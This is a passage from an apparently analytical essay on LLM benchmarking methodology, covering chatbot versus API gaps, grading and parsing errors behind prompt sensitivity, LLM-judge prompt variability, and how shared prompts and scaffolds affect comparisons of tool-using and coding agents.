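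Some reversals are still hard to dismiss. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking led GPT 5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API but trailed it by 3.1 points as a chatbot. Someone choosing between the two chatbots by their API scores would have picked the one that did worse on BBQ.

### Whether the system prompt explains the gap

The further experiment changed only the system prompt, so it also shows how much a chatbot's own prompt affects a model. The chatbot's prompt lowered the average score by nearly 6 points for both Gemini 3 Flash Fast and GPT 5.3 Instant and by about 3 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, but it hardly changed the scores of the two Claude models.

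Adding the prompts did not make the API a good substitute for the chatbots. Wang and colleagues report an average absolute difference between the two of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The averages calculated from the benchmark scores in their appendix are smaller, but they don't improve either, at 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. With the added prompt, the API still differed significantly from the chatbot in 22 of 45 comparisons.

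Taking the direction of the differences into account, however, the published prompts cut the API's average lead over the chatbots from 3.4 points to 0.5 for these five systems. The prompts therefore lowered scores by about the right amount overall, but often on the wrong benchmarks. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0% with the published prompt, yet the chatbot scored 91.3%. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% without the prompt and 92.6% with it, but only 75.0% as a chatbot.

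One possible reason is that the prompts were wrong. The researchers used publicly circulated texts, which may have been incomplete or out of date. The chatbots may also have used different versions of the models, since developers generally do not reveal which version answers a given request. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference in tests of four models on two benchmarks. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests.

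Adding the system prompts lowered the API's agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the chatbots' agreement. The system prompts may therefore explain much of the chatbots' inconsistency, even though adding them did not reproduce the chatbots' accuracy on particular benchmarks.

### Comparing products or comparing models

Critics can object that testing models with their default prompts compares products rather than models, because the prompts' effects no longer cancel out. In the Stanford data, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT 5.3 Instant by 4.5 points when neither has a system prompt and by 10.2 when each has its own published one. More than half of the larger lead comes from the prompts, so it could badly mislead a company that plans to write its own.

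The obvious argument for default prompts is that people use language models as products. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to figures cited by Wang and colleagues, and they can't remove its system prompt. If that prompt makes the answers worse, users get the worse answers, and a comparison that removes it describes a service they don't use.

This is a good reply, but it supports going further than changing the system prompt. The Stanford experiment suggests that an evaluator can't reproduce a chatbot by sending its published prompt through the API, so anyone who wants to know how well a chatbot serves its users has to test the chatbot itself.

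Testing chatbots through their websites is slow and hard to repeat. The Stanford researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the roughly 7,300 questions for each chatbot would take six days. Developers' terms of service may also forbid automated use of their websites.

### Prompts that are hidden or can change

A developer can replace a hidden prompt without telling anyone, and nobody outside the company can check it. A chatbot's score therefore describes the product on the dates of the test, and an evaluator who repeats the test a month later may be measuring a different product. This is much less of a problem for open models, because their default prompts are in public template files that an evaluator can save and publish with the results. Those defaults can change too, as Moonshot AI's did in January 2026, but anyone can still run the old version.

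Developers might also write their default prompts to score well on the benchmark. The published prompts in the Stanford study show little sign of this, since they lowered scores by about 3 points on average. But a well-known leaderboard that used default prompts would give developers a reason to do it.

Whether such tuning is unfair depends on who receives the prompt. If a developer ships everyone an instruction to work through calculations carefully, users get the benefit that the benchmark measures. A developer that supplies the instruction only for the test is fitting the prompt to a test whose result it has an interest in. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only the prompt that the public receives on the day of the test. The evaluator should also confirm that the developer chose the prompt, because test software sometimes assigns one to another company's model, as OpenAI's simple-evals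 does for two Claude models.

A chatbot's default prompt matters little to people who build their own applications. They usually write one set of instructions and want to know which model will follow it best. A shared prompt that resembles theirs is closer to how they will use the model than any developer's default.

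## How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Fitting prompts to models and averaging over many prompts make the most sense if rewording a prompt changes how well a model answers. Some researchers argue instead that a model often gives the same correct answer under every wording but in different forms, and that a rigid grading program recognises only some of them. The large interactions that Mizrahi and colleagues measured could come from either cause. If the cause is grading, one shared prompt with better grading may be enough. The evidence comes from studies that changed the task instruction, the question or the grader's instructions, not the system prompt.

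### A correct answer that earns no credit

A public leaderboard for open models once required answers to mathematics problems to end with the words "Final answer is", the answer, and then "I hope it is correct." Five worked examples in the prompt demonstrated the format. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a solution that ended by concluding that someone has 5 cars, with the 5 in a box, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting. The grading program did not find the required phrase, so it recorded no answer. Other correct answers failed at a later stage because the program could not, for instance, interpret "100%" or match 1/3 with 0.333333.

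These scoring faults lowered some models' results far more than others', although all the models had the same prompt. DeepSeek's models usually box their answers, and their mathematics scores almost tripled when Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models with a more flexible scoring program. The Qwen models' scores more than doubled, while the average gain across all models was 4.7 points. In the overall ranking, which included other benchmarks, the top four stayed in place but many models rose by 200 places or more. Earlier, in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed had questioned that model's low mathematics score, and a maintainer replied that correct answers did not count without the expected closing sentence.

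If a grader never accepts a wrong answer, then:

measured score = share of answers that are correct × share of correct answers that the grader recognises

Rewording a prompt can change either factor. On MMLU-Pro, *ABCD* (2026) found that a common extraction rule worked on more than 95% of most models' outputs but only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, but the grader recognises 95% of one model's correct answers and 75% of the other's, so they score 76% and 60%. If a new wording fixed the second model's formatting and raised its recognition rate to 95%, its score would rise by 16 points even though it answered no more questions correctly.

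Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured such errors for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They asked every model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, and did not vary the prompt. They compared a pattern-matching grader's scores with labels from a language model, and those labels matched human graders' judgments 97.5% of the time. The table gives some of the pattern-matching grader's errors in percentage points.

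| Model and task | Answer not found | Answer found but misjudged | Total | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | 17.6 places down |
| Gemma 3 4B, multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 6.2 places up |
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 | 13.3 places down |
| Llama 3 70B, questions about a passage | −0.1 | −18.3 | −18.4 | 6.5 places up |

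Qwen3 32B nearly always used the required phrase, so it probably lost its points by writing more than the single letter the grader expected. Llama 3 70B lost 18 points on the passage questions but still rose in the ranking because many other models lost more. Grading errors, like prompt effects, distort a ranking only when they affect models unequally.

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which used linguistics olympiad problems, found that formatting errors were common even in frontier models' raw outputs. Better parsing raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The gap between the two barely changed, but both gained about 14 points relative to any model whose outputs already parsed correctly.

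Better parsing does not always change the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction of Korean answers and found the rankings by category nearly unchanged. It had originally counted unreadable answers as wrong, partly because following a format instruction in Korean is itself an ability. That choice is fair if other software must read the model's answers, but poor if the score is meant to measure mathematical knowledge.

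### Twelve wordings and two kinds of grading

*Flaw or Artifact?* tested whether better grading eliminates prompt sensitivity. It covered four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For each benchmark, it used 12 prompt templates that varied the task instruction, the layout and the way of asking for the answer.

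They first graded the results with traditional rules. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. On NarrativeQA, which contains questions about stories, they counted the words that the model's answer shared with the correct answer. On MATH, they extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct answer. They then graded the results with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer and decided whether the two answers matched.

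The researchers then ranked the models under each template and calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings. The table shows the averages.

| Benchmark | Models | Traditional rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
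| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | All 7 | – | 0.81 |

(The paper's text gives the first figure as 0.31 in one place, and has 0.40 for NarrativeQA where its table has 0.59.)

The improvement on ARC-Challenge is very large. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 could mean that 60% of template pairs gave the same order and the rest differed by one swap. GPQA-Diamond still shows a lot of disagreement, perhaps because small models score close together on such a hard, short test. On MATH, the traditional rule did as well as the judge, so good grading does not always require a language model.

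On the multiple-choice benchmarks, however, the judge read answers that the models had written out, while the traditional rule only compared probabilities. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the models write their answers rather than from the change of grader.

The paper's main example is Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under the traditional rule, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would achieve 25%, so with some templates the rule seems to have captured almost none of the model's ability. With the judge, the text gives a range of 17 points and a standard deviation of 0.5. These figures are incompatible, because 12 scores with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least about 3.5, even if the other ten scores lie halfway between the highest and lowest. The paper's tables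 list no ranges, but they give a standard deviation of 0.46 points, or 0.48 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The range was therefore probably 1.7 points, which makes the paper's case stronger.

The second judge gave nearly the same average scores. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when the model judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The choice of judge can therefore affect how sensitive a model appears.

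Human graders provide the most direct evidence on whether the answers themselves change. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time, which *Flaw or Artifact?* treats as a sign that wording has little effect. On the other 27% (48% on GPQA-Diamond), changing the template changed whether the model was right, and better grading cannot remove those changes. The total score can still stay steady, because gains on some questions may offset losses on others.

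*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows how much badly scoring the answers to one prompt can affect measured prompt sensitivity. Three models answered MMLU questions under four wordings, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompt wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the length limit cut them off. Counting those answers as wrong would raise the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

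### Changes to the question itself

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much more sensitivity in models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the question text with typos, stray characters, paraphrases, and added material such as personas. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change, such as typos or missing words, lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points and none of the six open models' scores by more than 1.2. These small drops fit the findings of *Flaw or Artifact?* fairly well. GPT-5 was an exception, with a drop of 5.7 points, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning.

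A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues did not compare graders and ran each test only once, so their results cannot show how much of this came from wrong answers, from answers the grader could not read, or from chance. Typos probably make questions harder, but it is less clear why padding the prompt with stray characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by as much as 21.6 points. Unreadable answers may be part of the reason.

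### Rewording the judge's instructions

An LLM judge needs a prompt too, and its verdicts may depend on the wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having each of five judge models evaluate the same answers with an original prompt and four paraphrases of it.

They measured agreement between verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When a judge received the same prompt repeatedly, kappa was 0.89. Across different wordings, the paper's headline figure is 0.24, although the values in its table of judging tasks average 0.40. Even the higher figure is far below the 0.80 that human annotators achieved with the same wordings.

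Subasic and colleagues then used one judge to rank GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus under all five wordings, with 100 samples per task. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to last and GPT-4o anywhere from first to third. The average Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.18, so two wordings typically disagreed about two or three of the six pairs of models. On one set of everyday dialogues, the order never changed. On three other tasks, the average tau ranged from 0.64 to 0.83.

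Replacing a rigid scoring rule with an LLM judge can move the sensitivity from the task prompt to the judge's prompt. Using the same judge and judging instructions for every model has the same limits as using the same task prompt. It cancels out strictness that affects the models equally, but not the judge's preference for one model's way of writing.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge decided yes or no whether an answer matched a known one. On SQuAD v2, Subasic and colleagues' judge rated correctness from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for a change in wording to shift the line between, for example, a 4 and a 5. The results also give the four models' ranks but not the gaps between their scores, so the models may have been nearly tied.

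*JudgeSense* (2026) supports the idea that rating scales contribute to prompt sensitivity. It gave 25 judge models two wordings of each instruction and compared each judge's agreement across the two wordings with its consistency under a single wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the task with an ordered scale was the least stable.

Subasic and colleagues also found that on yes-or-no tasks, the original wording matched the most common verdict of the five wordings 94.7% of the time, compared with 44% on other tasks. But chance-corrected agreement (kappa) on the yes-or-no tasks was only 0.21, so much of the raw agreement may reflect one verdict being far more common than the other. Those tasks also concerned matters such as whether a reply was interesting. The researchers did not test how rewording affects yes-or-no comparisons with a known answer, which *Flaw or Artifact?*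 proposes as the remedy.

Scores often depend more on the choice of judge model than on the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* includes a safety test of answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between the two for 12.4%. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and their interaction for 5.6%.

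*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges and found that design choices rarely affected accuracy but greatly affected leniency. Detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching judge models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Leniency raises scores most for the model with the most borderline answers, so even a consistent judge can favour one model over another.

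These problems don't justify returning to rigid rules that miss correct answers. An evaluator can limit the judge to yes-or-no comparisons where a correct answer exists, and use several wordings of the judge's prompt. Testing several judge prompts takes less compute than testing many task prompts, because the judge can regrade saved answers. On three datasets, Subasic and colleagues averaged the judge's scores over five wordings. The averages correlated with human scores at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original wording. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from judging each answer five times rather than from varying the wording.

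### Two estimates of the size of the effect

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, measured its prompt effect of about 14% by varying the user prompt while 15 models summarised 850 EU legal documents. The researchers scored the summaries in three ways, and the apparent effect of the prompt depended on the method.

| Measure | Average rise from generic to specific prompt | Gap between best and worst model | Rise as share of gap | Average Kendall's tau between prompts |
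|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 (similarity to a reference, word by word) | 0.028 | 0.121 | 23% | 0.51 |
| SemScore (similarity of overall meaning) | 0.008 | 0.188 | 4% | 0.64 |
| Factual Correctness (LLM judge) | 0.027 | 0.470 | 6% | 0.70 |
| Average of the three | 0.021 | 0.242 | 9% | 0.68 |

The LLM judge produced the most stable ranking, probably in part because it separated the models most widely. The average rise in the combined score is 9% of the gap. The 14% figure is higher because it measures how far a typical model's scores varied in either direction.

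The prompts also differed in more than wording, because the specific one told the models more about the expected answer by asking for four sections modelled on the reference summaries. The generic prompt appears in the paper as "Translate the following text," but this is probably a mistake for "Summarise", since the models scored almost as well with the generic prompt as with the specific one.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* kept the system prompt fixed and found larger effects across 58 user prompts. For five of the six models, the table shows the correlation between the model's scores for 2,780 research articles and one expert's scores.

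| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Scores averaged over all 58 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Magistral | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

GPT-4.1-mini did better with its worst prompt than DeepSeek R1 did with its best, so no choice of prompts would reverse their order. Llama 4 Scout could come close to last or beat GPT-4.1-mini's average of 0.40, depending on the prompt. The best prompts for Gemma 3, the sixth model, tended to be the worst for GPT-4.1-mini (correlation −0.68), so tuning a shared prompt on either model would put the other at a disadvantage.

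The scoring method explains some of this sensitivity. In one typical set of results, Gemma 3 gave 95% of the articles a score of three out of four, so the correlation depends on the few articles that received a different score. Prompts that allowed fractional scores spread the scores out and generally improved Gemma 3's correlation, although they made GPT-4.1-mini's worse. A length limit also cut off some of Gemma 3's answers before they reached a score. Its highest correlation under any single prompt, 0.47, came from only the 161 articles that received a usable score.

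### Why close rankings change first

A new prompt reverses the order of two models only if it changes the difference between their scores by more than the original gap. In *MÖVE*, neighbours among the 15 models were on average 0.017 apart, so changing the difference by 0.02 is enough to swap two models at that distance, while swapping the best and worst would take a change of more than 0.24. The largest move in the study was seven places. In the crowded middle of the ranking, a typical shift of 0.034 could move a model that far if the seven models it passed kept the same scores and were about 0.005 apart.

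Longer leaderboards make the same sensitivity look worse. If all 39 models in *MÖVE* covered the same range as these 15, neighbours would be 0.006 apart on average, so a small shift in score would move a model past more of them. The number of places a model moves is therefore a poor measure of how much the prompt affects it. Brittlebench's figure of 63% has a similar weakness, because it counts a swap between two nearly equal models as a change in the ranking.

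A grading error of 1 point can decide the order of two models with close scores but won't reverse a wide gap. The 24-point error for Qwen3 32B could overturn most rankings.

### An experiment to separate the causes

These studies leave the dispute open because each one varies only part of the process. *Flaw or Artifact?* combined 12 prompts with two kinds of grading, but the models it tested are now old. Subasic and colleagues varied the judge's prompt but not the task prompt. Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models but did not compare graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* offers a framework that includes prompts, models and judges, but its analysis does not capture interactions between the tested model and the judge.

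A better experiment would use a fully crossed design, in which every combination of conditions is run more than once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this design for language models that rate texts. Six current frontier models could answer 500 questions under ten wordings of one system prompt, twice each, giving 60,000 answers. Eight graders would then score every answer: a strict pattern-matching rule, a flexible parser, and two judge models with three prompt wordings each. This would produce 480,000 verdicts without any further answers from the tested models. People would also grade a random sample without knowing which model or prompt produced each answer.

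The repeated runs would show how much interaction between model and prompt to expect from chance. If the interaction were well above that level under the strict rule but not under the human grades, scoring would be the main cause, and a shared prompt with a good grader would be enough for tests of this kind. If it were still well above that level under the human grades, the wording would be changing which models answer correctly, and better grading could not make a single shared prompt neutral.

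## Whether shared prompts stay fair when models use tools

Better grading doesn't help when a prompt changes what a model does before it answers. When a model uses a tool, such as a calculator or a command line, it writes a call, a program runs the call, and the model reads the result before acting again. The prompt may affect whether the model looks something up, which tool it picks and when it stops.

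Evaluators disagree about whether uniform prompting is still an adequate control when models use tools. Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold usually enough to compare models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, argue that evaluators should assess model, scaffold and task together, because a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another.

Small differences in how a shared prompt affects each model matter more on long tasks because they compound. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the previous one. On average, the models completed 95% of requests that came one at a time but only 51% of the chains. If steps succeeded independently, a model with a 97% success rate per step would finish 54% of 20-step chains, and one with 96% would finish 44%. A shared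 prompt that lowered one model's success rate by one percentage point per step could therefore lower its success rate on the whole task by ten. Cuadron and Gupta did not vary the prompt, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

### Changing the system prompt

*GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark of geographic and environmental tasks, varied the system prompt. Switching from the test software's default prompt to a newer version raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 25.8% to 48.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 30.1% to 41.9%, so Gemini went from leading by 4.3 points to trailing by 6.5. Each score came from a single run, and three other Gemini runs with the newer prompt averaged 48.0%, so the two models may perform about equally well with that prompt.

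The benchmark uses the newer prompt for every model because changing the prompt moved scores by more than any gap between neighbouring models in its ranking. Haiku gained 10.8 points more than Gemini from the change, and giving both models the same prompt doesn't cancel that difference.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that a small manual edit to the system prompt of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, could raise scores as much as reinforcement learning did. Researchers who compare training methods under different system prompts could easily mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of training.

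### Five wordings, with and without tools

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), the most detailed study of shared prompts and tools, varied the task instruction. It tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on questions about molecules, graphs (networks of nodes and links), written music, financial tables and mathematics. Each domain had five wordings of the instruction, which differed in how they arranged the question and its material and how they asked for the answer. None of the wordings mentioned tools.

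They ran the same questions under several conditions:

- The model answers directly, on a line marked for the answer.
- It writes out its reasoning first.
- It reads a description of the tools and can make up to six calls, each as a line of plain text.
- It has the same tools, but every one replies "no information".
- The prompt already contains the report that the right tool would have returned, so the model needs no call. (The researchers used this condition only for molecules, graphs and music.)

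The researchers measured the stability of each comparison by its wording spread. If D(w) is model A's accuracy minus model B's under wording w, then:

S(A, B) = highest D(w) − lowest D(w)

On the molecule questions, tools raised every model's accuracy by 23 to 56 points over answering directly. But the median spread in accuracy across prompt wordings was 17 points with tools, compared with 2 points when the prompt supplied the report. In 4 of the 15 pairs of models, each model beat the other by more than 5 points under at least one wording. No pair reversed like this without tools.

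Part of the contrast between 0.17 and 0.02 could be a ceiling effect, since every model scored at least 98% with the report supplied, so the gaps between models could not vary much. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing 27% of the molecule reports with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 23 to 26 points, but the spread was not detectably wider for any pair of models than when they answered directly. Access to the same information therefore seems to make the comparison more stable.

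### A missed call

One question asks how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) are in the molecule C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br. The answer is ten (eight carbons and two bromines). Qwen3-8B has a tool that counts heavy atoms. Under four of the five wordings, the model calls the tool and answers correctly.

Under the remaining wording, which shows the molecule before the question, the model starts counting the atoms in prose and reaches its output limit without calling the tool. The software then adds an answer line, and the model chooses the wrong answer. When the prompt includes the tool's report, Qwen3-8B answers correctly under all five wordings, so the wording affected only whether the model obtained the report.

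Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generalise the example with an identity. Let c(w) be the share of questions on which a model makes at least one call under wording w, a₁(w) its accuracy on those questions and a₀(w) its accuracy on the others. Then:

accuracy(w) = a₀(w) + c(w) × (a₁(w) − a₀(w))

On the molecule tasks, models that called a tool were right 97–100% of the time under every prompt wording, so their overall accuracy was higher when they called one more often.

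To separate the two influences, the researchers compare each wording with the model's results pooled over all five. With bars marking the pooled values, the part of the change in accuracy that comes from call frequency is:

C(w) = ½ × (c(w) − c̄) × [(a₁(w) − a₀(w)) + (ā₁ − ā₀)]

The rest comes from changes in accuracy with or without a call. Suppose a model calls a tool on 80% of questions overall, and is 98% accurate when it does and 50% accurate when it doesn't. Its pooled accuracy is 88.4%. Under one wording, it calls a tool on only 60% of questions. Its accuracy is still 98% with a call but 46% without one, so it scores 77.2%. Of the 11.2 points lost, 10 come from calling less often.

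The "call share" measures how much of the variation in the gap between two models is associated with this component. It is the covariance between the gap and the difference in the models' C(w), divided by the variance of the gap. The table compares tool use with reasoning without tools, and counts each pair of models once for each input format, such as a chemical name or a formula.

| Domain | What the tools return | Pairs with a wider spread | Median change in spread | Call share |
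|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | The answer | 37 of 60 | +12 points | 94% |
| Graphs | The answer | 12 of 45 | +3 points | 75% |
| Music | The answer to some questions | 17 of 45 | +6 points | 57% |
| Tables | Values the model must combine | 15 of 45 | +8 points | 6% |
| Mathematics | Values the model must combine | 5 of 15 | +4 points | 7% |

The call share is correlational and doesn't prove that a missed call caused a wrong answer, because the questions on which a model skips the tool may differ from those on which it calls it. Supplying the reports gives stronger evidence of cause, because it removes the need to call while keeping the questions the same.

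### Interfaces that removed the effect

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then ran several variations of the molecule test on groups of three models. The table shows how many pairs had a wider spread with tools than with direct answers.

| Version of the test | Pairs with a wider spread |
|---|---|
| Original plain-text calls | 10 of 12 |
| Each model's native tool-calling interface | 0 of 12 |
| A second description of the tools | 0 of 12 |
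| A third description of the tools | 9 of 12 |
| Software refuses the first answer given without a call | 1 of 12 |
| No instruction about the form of the answer | 7 of 12 |
| Four times the output limit (two models) | 4 of 4 |

A native interface declares the tools through the model's own chat template, and the model calls them in the structured format it learned in training. With that interface or the second description, the models called a tool on nearly every question under every wording. Raising the output limit barely changed how often the models called tools, so most of the missed calls were not caused by models running out of space.

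Instructions about the form of the answer explain some of the failures. "Respond with only the option letter" can reasonably mean that the model shouldn't write a tool call. Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers tested separately, called a tool on at most 3% of molecule and graph questions under that wording and on at least 61% under the others. Once they removed the clause, it called a tool every time. The shared prompt contained a conflict, and models differed in how they resolved it. But removing the clause had much less effect on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, and the six main models barely agreed on which wordings encouraged tool calls (Kendall's W was at most 0.13), so dropping one bad wording wouldn't have fixed the comparison.

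In one small experiment, moving the tool description from the user's message to the system prompt had opposite effects on how consistently two models used tools. Qwen3-8B called a tool on every molecule question under every wording after the move. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range of call frequencies across wordings widened from 22 to 52 points.

### Where the sensitivity persisted

The native interface was less effective outside molecules and music. It reduced the number of widened pairs from 4 of 9 to 1 on graphs, and from 6 of 9 to 4 on tables. In mathematics it widened two of three pairs, although plain-text calls had widened none. Across wordings, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency still ranged from 28% to 90% on tables, and Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84% in mathematics.

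In these two domains, a tool's result is only a step towards the answer. The model must choose the right tool, give it the right input, combine the results and stop in time, and the prompt's wording could affect any of these. Tools that returned no information widened the spread for 32 of 45 pairs on tables, more than working tools did. Four of the models often kept calling these tools until they ran out of calls.

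Wording can also affect how a model uses a tool result it already has. *MemToC* (2026) studied cases in which a tool's result contradicts a model's memory. Removing one neutral sentence, which said that the model could not call the tool again, made the model follow correct tool results 9.3 points less often but had no clear effect on its resistance to wrong ones.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide good evidence about the models and wordings they tested, but they don't establish how common the problem is. When they resampled the wordings as well as the questions, only 6 of the 37 widened molecule results still had an interval above zero. The models are also small by current standards. Within the Qwen3 family, those with at least 14 billion parameters called a tool under almost every wording, though the older Qwen2.5-72B was the most erratic model in the study. Newer models with more training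 in tool use may well be steadier.

If a benchmark is meant to measure tool use, failing to make a needed tool call is still a real failure, because a user who phrases a request that way gets the wrong answer. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting gap as a difference in chemical knowledge, or to assume that it holds under other wordings.

### Coding scores under different scaffolds

Besides a question and a list of tools, a coding agent needs a scaffold, which supplies the system prompt, controls how errors are returned to the model and trims the conversation when it grows too long. Experiments that swap scaffolds therefore change much more than the wording of the prompt.

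In 2025, switching scaffolds could change scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. In Brand and Denain's own runs, some models often could not call the tools at all. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in their set-up, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold.

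The advantage of vendors' own scaffolds may have shrunk as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified as 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, and 63.7% in its vendor's scaffold. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2%. But vendors reported the higher scores themselves, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training.

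### Current models

Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five models in four common scaffolds on three benchmarks of computer work. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. The table gives Claude's score minus GPT's, in points.

| Scaffold | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | +4.2 | −0.7 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | −1.0 | −5.4 | −12.7 |
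| DeepSeek Harness | −5.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| PI | −7.2 | −8.2 | −30.2 |
| Each vendor's own | +5.2 | −2.0 | −6.3 |

On Terminal-Bench 4, the choice of common scaffold changes the gap between the models by 38 points and changes which model leads. Each model attempted the 63 tasks only once per scaffold, and Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which chance could easily produce. The change in the gap is harder to attribute to chance. OpenHands was the most favourable common scaffold for Claude on all three benchmarks, and PI was the least favourable.

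The run records suggest one reason that scaffolds suit models differently. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the task's time. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands. Kimi K3 failed one image-editing task in PI because a program waited indefinitely for input. It made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the cause and passed. Each scaffold treats every model the same way, but only openJiuwen stops a hung command when the model hasn't set a limit.

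Liu and Han (2026) found much smaller effects in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which used repeated runs of seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet on 445 easier tasks, their scores differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Capable models can apparently do equally well with very different instructions, at least when repairing code.

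But averages can hide interactions between models and scaffolds. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably in part because OpenCode doesn't resume a response that hits the length limit. On first runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Qwen by 3.4 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 12.8 in OpenCode, so the size of its lead depended heavily on the shared scaffold.

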